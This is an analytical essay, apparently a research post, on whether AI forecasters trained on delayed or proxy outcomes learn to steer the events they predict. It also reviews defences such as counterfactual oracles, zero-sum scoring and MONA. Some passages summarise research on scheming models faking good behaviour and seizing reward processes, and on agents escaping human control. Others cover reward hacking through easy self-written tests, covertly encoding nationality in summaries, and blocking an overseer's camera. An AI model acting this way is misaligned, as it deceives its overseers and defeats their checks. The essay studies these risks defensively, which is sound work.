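Economists have a similar problem when they study policies that take years to work. The surrogate index, by Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), predicts the long-term result from several short-term ones. Medical researchers do something similar when they measure tumour size instead of waiting to count deaths. With the surrogate index, researchers first use older data to estimate

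μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

the average long-term outcome Y for people with short-term results S and background X. Then they run a new experiment, calculate μ for each person from the early results, and compare the average in the treated group with the average in the control group.

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a job-training program in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year data. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares estimates from the index with estimates from actual revenue over 18 months. The two sets of estimates were indistinguishable after the first month. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably beat the existing policy, so predicting long-term revenue from early results matters.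 *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which uses Netflix experiments, concludes that faster testing is probably worth the loss of reliability.

The method depends on the surrogate condition, which requires that who got the treatment doesn't help predict the long-term outcome once researchers know the early results and people's backgrounds. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits this into two requirements. The whole long-term effect must pass through the early results, and nothing unmeasured may affect both the early and the late results. For example, people with more free time may watch more of a streaming service and also keep their subscriptions longer, which would make an extra hour of viewing look more valuable than it is. A change to the service could then raise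 viewing but reduce the number of people who stay, which researchers call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists a further assumption, that early results predict late ones in the new experiment as they did in the older data.

A published forecast can easily break the surrogate condition. Suppose the newspaper's engineers use one month of deposits to predict whether a bank will fail within a year. In older data, banks that lost a tenth of their deposits in a month failed 40% of the time, usually because their loans were bad. Then the newspaper publishes a forecast that frightens the depositors of a sound bank, and they withdraw a tenth of its deposits in a month. The engineers would give this bank a 40% chance of failing, but most of the money returns by June, and only 12% of such banks fail. Two banks with the same loss of deposits therefore have different chances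 of failing, depending on whether the forecast caused the loss.

### Signals that the forecast can move

The important question for an outcome-scored forecaster is whether people's reactions to the forecast can change the earlier signal before the engineers read it.

| Stand-in signal | Remaining wait | Can the published forecast move it first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market price before publication | None | No |
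| Market price after publication | An hour or more | Yes, if traders react |
| The model's own later forecast | Until that forecast | Yes, through the event or the news about it |
| Rubric score | None | No |
| Other forecasters' answers | Until all the answers are in | Only if the others see it before answering |
| Surrogate index | Weeks to years | Yes, if early reactions are among the measures |

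Suppose a market gives the newspaper's bank a 70% chance of failing within a year, and that this is the true chance regardless of what anyone publishes. The newspaper publishes its forecast at noon, and within an hour traders move the price halfway from 70% to the forecast. The engineers read the price a day later and use Levy's cross-entropy as the loss.

| Forecast | Loss against the price before publication | Loss against the price a day later | Average loss against the outcome a year later |
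| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

A forecast of 90% moves the price to 80%. It scores better than a forecast of 70%, despite being 10 points from the price, because cross-entropy is lower when the price is closer to certainty. The best-scoring forecast is about 90%. Scoring against the one-day price therefore rewards an exaggeration that the late outcome would penalize, even though the forecast never affects the bank. The incentivized episode, Joe Carlsmith's term for the span of consequences that training responds to, lasts only a day here, but it includes the traders' reaction.

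The size of the problem depends on the traders and on the loss function. If traders moved the price only a tenth of the way toward the forecast, the best-scoring forecast would be about 72%. If the engineers used the squared gap between forecast and price, 70% would still score best, but the traders' reaction would cut the penalty for forecasting 90% from 0.04 to 0.01. With that loss, if traders copied the forecast exactly, every forecast would get a perfect score and the model would learn nothing.

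Lee and colleagues suggest using a later price, particularly when it has moved far from the original one and is close to 0% or 100%. That makes sense for questions that the model's forecasts don't affect. When forecasts are published, this approach would tend to select the cases where they had moved the market most.

Reading the price before the forecast is published removes the reward for moving the price. Levy's setup does this, because the software collected each price at the time of the forecast. The protection is weaker if the newspaper publishes every week, because this week's price already includes traders' reaction to last week's forecast. Training wouldn't reward the model for that reaction, but the model would still learn from a price that its earlier forecasts had moved.

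A rubric fixed in advance is harder to influence, because the judge doesn't use anything that happens after the forecast, but its criteria still matter. Chai and colleagues prove that if each segment score equals the forecast's expected reward, the scores give the same average training update as the final outcome, with less noise. But a judge that predicted rewards this well would also give credit for influence. In the earlier example, where an event has a 70% chance and an influence strength of 0.2, it would prefer a forecast of 76.7%, which scores best once readers have reacted. A judge that only assesses whether the evidence supports the probability would prefer 70%, so it is safer for a forecaster whose predictions people act on, even though it is a less perfect substitute for the outcome.

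None of these experiments measured whether publishing an AI forecast moves a market price. Lee and colleagues report that a trained model made profitable bets on Polymarket, but the bets were simulated, so they couldn't affect the price. The halfway reaction in the example is therefore an assumption. The newspaper could measure the actual reaction within a day by publishing at random times and comparing the prices just before and an hour after.

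## Is a long delay a safeguard against forecasts that steer outcomes?

A long delay gives some protection, but engineers shouldn't rely on it. It slows any training that rewards steering, and where a forecast's influence fades, it can shrink the reward to almost nothing. It doesn't help much if the influence lasts, or if most of the training comes from questions that resolve quickly and early signals. It also delays the discovery of harm.

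### Fewer rounds of training

Training mostly reinforces answers the model has already given. Suppose the newspaper's forecasts vary by about 10 points and, as in the bank-run example, replay pushes them from 70% towards 100%. If each round of publishing, waiting and training moves the forecast by about 10 points, reaching 100% takes three rounds. That could take three days with next-day questions, but it takes 27 months with nine-month questions, and in that time the newspaper might notice the problem or stop using the model. The delay helps in this way even if the forecasts' influence on outcomes doesn't fade.

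The delay is often shorter than it looks, because a forecast that starts a run can make its question resolve early. Engineers can avoid this by holding every outcome until the question's deadline. Even then, the forecast could move more than 10 points in a round, because training that favors higher forecasts may also make the model more likely to give forecasts it has never given before.

### Fading influence and replaced models

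If a forecast's influence halves every six months, delaying the score by a year cuts the gain from exaggerating to about 1/24 of what it would be with immediate scoring. The delay doesn't help with bank failures, because nobody can undo them, or with slow influence like that of the battery forecast, because only a late score can reward it.

Replacing the model during the wait doesn't reliably remove the credit either. Replay with importance weights can give the successor all of it, and even without replay the successor can get some if its answers are similar to the old model's.

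### Time to inspect forecasts

A nine-month wait gives engineers time to examine a forecast before they reward it. They could check whether depositors withdrew money in the days after publication, or whether rival forecasters gave very different probabilities. They could then drop suspicious forecasts from the training data. A next-day system such as FutureWorld leaves little time for this.

Some steering would be hard to find this way. In the earlier example with an influence strength of 0.2, the best-scoring forecast is 76.7%, but the event then happens only 71.3% of the time. The engineers would need about 280 resolved questions for that gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they couldn't run this check during the wait. They also couldn't use it to find forecasts that make themselves accurate, such as 90% in the bank-run example.

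Inspection doesn't require a late outcome anyway. Engineers who want nine months to examine next-day forecasts can wait nine months before training on them.

### Is distant feedback too weak to train on?

Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that AI systems will gain little from long-term planning and that developers will mostly train them on short-term results.

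One of Barak and Edelman's reasons is that skill matters less the further ahead someone predicts. Advanced weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over short periods, but their advantage shrinks as uncertainty grows. Barak and Edelman see a similar pattern in careers. In Swedish data, men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored lower than doctors on the army's cognitive tests (6.7 against 7.4) but earned three times as much.

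A long delay is a reason to doubt that a forecaster could plan how to steer an outcome. But training can reward steering that nobody planned, as it did when readers' reactions made forecasts of 90% score better than forecasts of 70%.

Distance does not necessarily weaken the reward for steering an outcome. In the simple model of influence, a forecaster gains nothing by departing from an honest forecast when b, the chance without a forecast, is 50%. But a forecaster who knows little about a distant event should fall back on how often such events happen, and for bank failures that might be 10%. With b = 10% and an influence strength of 0.2, the best-scoring forecast is 0%, which means telling readers that there is no risk. This forecast lowers the true chance to 8% and has an expected Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast. That gain is almost four times as large as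 in the example with b = 70%.

Barak and Edelman also argue that the training signal may shrink exponentially when a reward comes only after a long series of actions. If every action might lead to a dead end, few attempts reach a reward. The game-playing program AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which isn't possible in the real world. This is a serious obstacle for long chains of actions, but a forecast is a single action, and the noise in its score has the same upper limit after a year as after a day.

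They conclude that developers will build powerful systems using short-term objectives, and that this training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the goal is linked to the objective. For example, an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and then pass everything easily. They say training wouldn't encourage this because it rewards each task separately. Krueger and colleagues' experiments mostly support this, with exceptions, such as when software replaces the worst-scoring versions of a model with copies of the best.

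### Short questions and stand-in signals

If developers prefer short-term objectives, a forecaster may learn to steer outcomes long before it receives its first late score. For example, if the newspaper publishes 100 next-day forecasts every day and 100 one-year forecasts every month, after two years it has about 73,000 next-day results and 1,200 one-year results. Next-day questions then make up 98% of the training data.

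With a true chance of 70% and an influence strength of 0.2, it takes about 26,000 forecasts for the gain from exaggerating to match the random error in measuring it. The newspaper would publish that many next-day forecasts in under nine months. For one-year forecasts whose influence has faded to 0.05, it would need almost 10,000 years to publish enough.

The same model makes both kinds of forecast, so a tendency to exaggerate about tomorrow could carry over to forecasts about next year, though this has not been shown experimentally. The short questions could also reduce exaggeration. If readers can influence only a tenth of them and the model treats them all alike, the average influence strength falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the best-scoring forecast falls from 76.7% to 70.4%. But the model could instead learn to exaggerate only about outcomes readers can influence, such as share prices, and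 not about others, such as the weather.

Stand-in signals, such as a market price read a day after publication, shorten the feedback loop for the one-year questions too. Carlsmith expects long tasks to push developers toward such signals, because there isn't enough time to train a model on many year-long attempts to raise a company's profits. Developers may instead reward behavior that looks likely to raise profits later.

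### Finding harm late

A long delay also lets damage build up before the engineers can detect it. Suppose the newspaper publishes 1,000 nine-month forecasts a month, and its model says 76.7% when the honest answer is 70%. Each forecast raises the chance of the event by 1.3 points. By the time the first month's questions have all resolved, the newspaper has published about 9,000 forecasts and caused about 120 extra events. If it published next-day forecasts at the same rate, the engineers would have 280 results in about nine days, and the forecasts would have caused about four extra events by then.

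Late results also make it harder to measure influence directly, as happened with Wisconsin's dropout forecasts.

### How far ahead can training reward steering?

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on models that might fake good behavior during training to gain power later, Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the span of consequences that training responds to. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can respond to a consequence more than six months after an action, so the episode lasts at most six months and may be much shorter.

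Rewarding late outcomes lengthens the period over which training can reward a forecast's effects. If the newspaper replays next-day forecasts, training can reward a forecast for sending depositors to the bank the next morning. If it replays nine-month forecasts, training can also reward a forecast for the effects of lenders leaving in April and the bank selling assets at a loss in June. Re-asking doesn't lengthen the period in this way, however late the outcome.

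A long delay gives strict protection in one case, when training ends for good before the outcome arrives. If the newspaper trains its model for six months and then stops, an outcome that arrives after nine months can't be used to reward the model's forecasts. But if the engineers save the forecasts and use them to train a later version of the same model, training has in effect continued, and it can again reward forecasts based on outcomes nine months later.

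The incentivized episode limits what training directly rewards, but a model could still learn a goal that extends beyond it. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes, which might learn to collect as many as possible over all time. He thinks longer episodes probably make such goals somewhat more likely, partly because the model gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences, though he calls some of his intuitions here very hazy. He also notes that a model seeking reward within a month-long episode would have an incentive to support attempts to seize control of the reward process if they would yield reward within the month. A longer wait leaves more time for such attempts.

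A commenter on Carlsmith's post said that the concept of the incentivized episode is confused, and that some of Carlsmith's conclusions about goals beyond the episode are therefore invalid. The commenter accepted that the implications might be small if the correction only changed "this can't happen, by definition" to "I expect this to be rare".

Carlsmith admits that the incentivized episode is hard to define precisely, and one difficulty matters for forecasters. If a supervisor perfectly predicted an action's consequences and rewarded the model at once, the updates would be the same as if the supervisor had waited, but Carlsmith leaves rewards based on predictions out of his definition. Market prices can have the same effect. If traders expect a forecast to start a run, rewarding the model based on that day's price can reward it for consequences months away. A short incentivized episode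 therefore doesn't guarantee that training ignores those consequences.

Other researchers see long horizons as dangerous in themselves. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that if people might withhold reward from an advanced AI system trained to maximize it, the system has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop. They think the same applies to other agents that plan over long periods, and that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable ones. A summary from their research center, CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), explains that testing whether a system would escape human control might give it the opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

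Barak and Edelman expect long-term agents to have little advantage over people who use short-term AI tools, so they disagree with Cohen and colleagues mainly about what these agents could do. A forecaster that only gives probabilities is very different from the agents that worry Cohen and colleagues. Still, their argument is a reason not to lengthen the delay as a safety measure, especially for a forecaster that can also take other actions.

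### Hiding forecasts until they have been scored

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a method that doesn't depend on delay. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody has read its answer:

R = I × S(F, o).

F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if people saw it.

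The newspaper could hide a random 5% of its model's forecasts, and in December the engineers would train only on those. Nobody could have reacted to the hidden forecasts, so the best-scoring answer is the chance of failure when nobody reads the forecast. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if no forecast is published, but a published forecast of 90% would cause enough panic to raise that chance to 90%. The published forecast would have an expected Brier score of 0.09, the same as a 10% forecast that caused no panic. If the 90% forecast were hidden, its expected score would be 0.73, which is much worse.

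Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When a prediction was published, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from unpublished predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For example, if the network predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6 without a published prediction, publishing the prediction raised the company's profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been exactly right. By their formula, the average squared error on published predictions would settle at about 19.

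That error can be useful. In the hospital example, retraining on patients who had received follow-up care led staff to stop arranging it. A model trained only on forecasts hidden from staff keeps forecasting the 40% risk that patients face without care, so staff keep arranging it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want to use the warnings to prevent them. But the hospital would have to withhold some warnings, so some patients who needed care might not get it.

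Long delays make this method much harder to use. With 1,000 forecasts a month, hiding 5% gives the engineers only 600 training examples a year. They also have to keep every forecast about a hidden question secret until it resolves. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's hidden answer would then be scored after people had read the second one's. So if the newspaper hides its March forecast for a bank, it can't publish one in April. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think users would probably ask again anyway, perhaps in different words. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only inside the AI's planning model. Real forecasts could then be published, but the result would depend on the quality of that model.

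Rival forecasters can also weaken the protection. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's. The only stable answers are ones that come true once people have read them, which is the result the method was meant to avoid.

A further objection is that a capable model could reason about self-fulfilling forecasts without meeting one in training, since it could know from history books that a trusted warning can start a bank run. Rubi and Johannes point out that historical training data contain no cases where the model's own forecast changed the outcome. A model that ignores its influence and one that would use it therefore score equally well in training, and the difference may appear only after release. They suspect that simple honest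 reporting is easier to learn, but they know of no training method that makes a model more likely to ignore its influence.

Hiding forecasts at random answers part of this objection. If the newspaper chooses which forecasts to hide only after the model has given them, the model can't save its self-fulfilling forecasts for the published cases. Those forecasts score badly when they are hidden, so training discourages them. Random hiding wouldn't control a model that had learned a goal other than its score. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists the effect of an oracle's advice on the outcome among the fundamental problems with oracles.

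Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This prevents it from writing a persuasive message, but a forecast of 90% is already a short answer and can still start a run.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) asks two or more forecasters what would happen under each possible decision. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the others' average score.

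Suppose a regulator must choose between two rescue plans for a bank, which would survive 50% of the time under plan A and 25% under plan B. A single forecaster is graded with a log score, where higher is better. If it reports both chances honestly, the regulator chooses plan A, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it reports 20% for plan A and is honest about plan B, the regulator chooses plan B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because the result is easier to predict. The forecaster improves its expected score by steering the regulator to the worse plan.

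Now suppose there are two forecasters and the regulator uses the more favorable forecast for each plan. If one lies about plan A, the other's honest 50% still leads the regulator to choose plan A. The liar scores −0.92 and the honest forecaster scores −0.69, so the liar's reward, which is the difference, is −0.22. Making the result more predictable doesn't raise this reward, because it improves both scores equally. Hudson proves that this kind of competition removes the incentive to influence the decision, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only such zero-sum scoring can do so.

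Hudson also tested the method in a small simulation with eight possible decisions, deliberately letting training reward the model for influencing the choice. Ordinary training made the model better at predicting the results of the chosen decisions but worse at predicting the results of all eight. Zero-sum training improved both kinds of prediction and reduced steering in a model that had already learned to steer.

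The method works with any delay because the forecasters wait for the same outcome. But the proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and the method covers only influence that passes through the listed decisions. The newspaper could use the method for a regulator with two plans, but it would be much harder to cover thousands of depositors reacting in different ways.

### Rewarding approval instead of outcomes

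Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which shortens the span of consequences that training rewards. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward. That reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what it led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, although the model still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval.

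MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests, so it got high rewards for bad code. The model trained with MONA got lower rewards but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect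 the model's performance.

The third setting comes closest to testing delay. A program in a simple grid world earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the task after the first box. The program could block the camera to push in a second box. When training counted rewards further into the future, the program cheated more often. It also tended to do the task better, particularly when the overseer's judgments were inaccurate.

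MONA doesn't solve the newspaper's problem by itself because a published forecast is a single step, and a reward based on the December score still depends on how readers reacted. The newspaper would have to replace the outcome with a judgment of the evidence and reasoning in March. Farquhar and colleagues show why that judgment has to be independent of later events. When they approved each loan summary according to how well a second, frozen model's decision turned out, the first model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. They also warn that basing approval on a prediction market could unintentionally reward a trick, since traders might notice the trick and expect it to work.

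The drawback of MONA is that training can't reward good ideas that the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. A forecaster trained with MONA might never become much better than its judge at weighing evidence. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would try better monitoring first.

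### Short and long delays compared

The table assumes that training compares forecasts of different events, so influence gets full credit. Unless a row lists other values, the true chance without a forecast is 70% and the influence strength is 0.2.

| Training signal | Delay | Does training reward influence? | How strongly? | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay of published forecasts | One day | Yes | Exaggerating improves the Brier score by 0.0027 | Proof that the score rewards influence, with no test on a language model |
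| Replay of published forecasts | One year | Yes, if the influence lasts | By 0.0001 if influence halves every six months, by 0.0027 if it doesn't fade, and by more if it grows | Proof that the wait alone removes nothing, and argument about how influence changes |
| Label-only training | One day | No | Not at all, though repeated training can carry forecasts to a self-fulfilling level | Proof, since the training formula doesn't include the published forecast |
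| Label-only training | One year | No | Not at all, and any drift is slower | Proof for the reward, argument for the speed of the drift |
| Re-asking | One day | Only if the new answers resemble the published ones | About 90% as strongly as replay in the bank-run example, where 95% of answers match | Argument, supported by experiments on very simple learners |
| Re-asking | One year | Only if the new answers resemble the published ones | Probably less, because more updates have changed the model | Argument |
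| Stand-in read after publication, such as a later market price | One day | Yes, if people's reactions move it | Possibly more than replay | Argument, since the size of the reaction is an assumption |
| Stand-in read after publication, such as a later market price | One year | Yes, if people's reactions move it | As strongly as for a one-day question if the engineers read it equally soon | Argument, since the size of the reaction is an assumption |
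| Stand-in fixed before publication, such as a judge's score | One day | No, unless the judge predicts readers' reactions | Not at all if the judge looks only at the evidence | Proof and small experiments by Farquhar and colleagues on later consequences, and argument for forecasts |
| Stand-in fixed before publication, such as a judge's score | One year | No, unless the judge predicts readers' reactions | Not at all if the judge looks only at the evidence | The same proof, experiments and argument |
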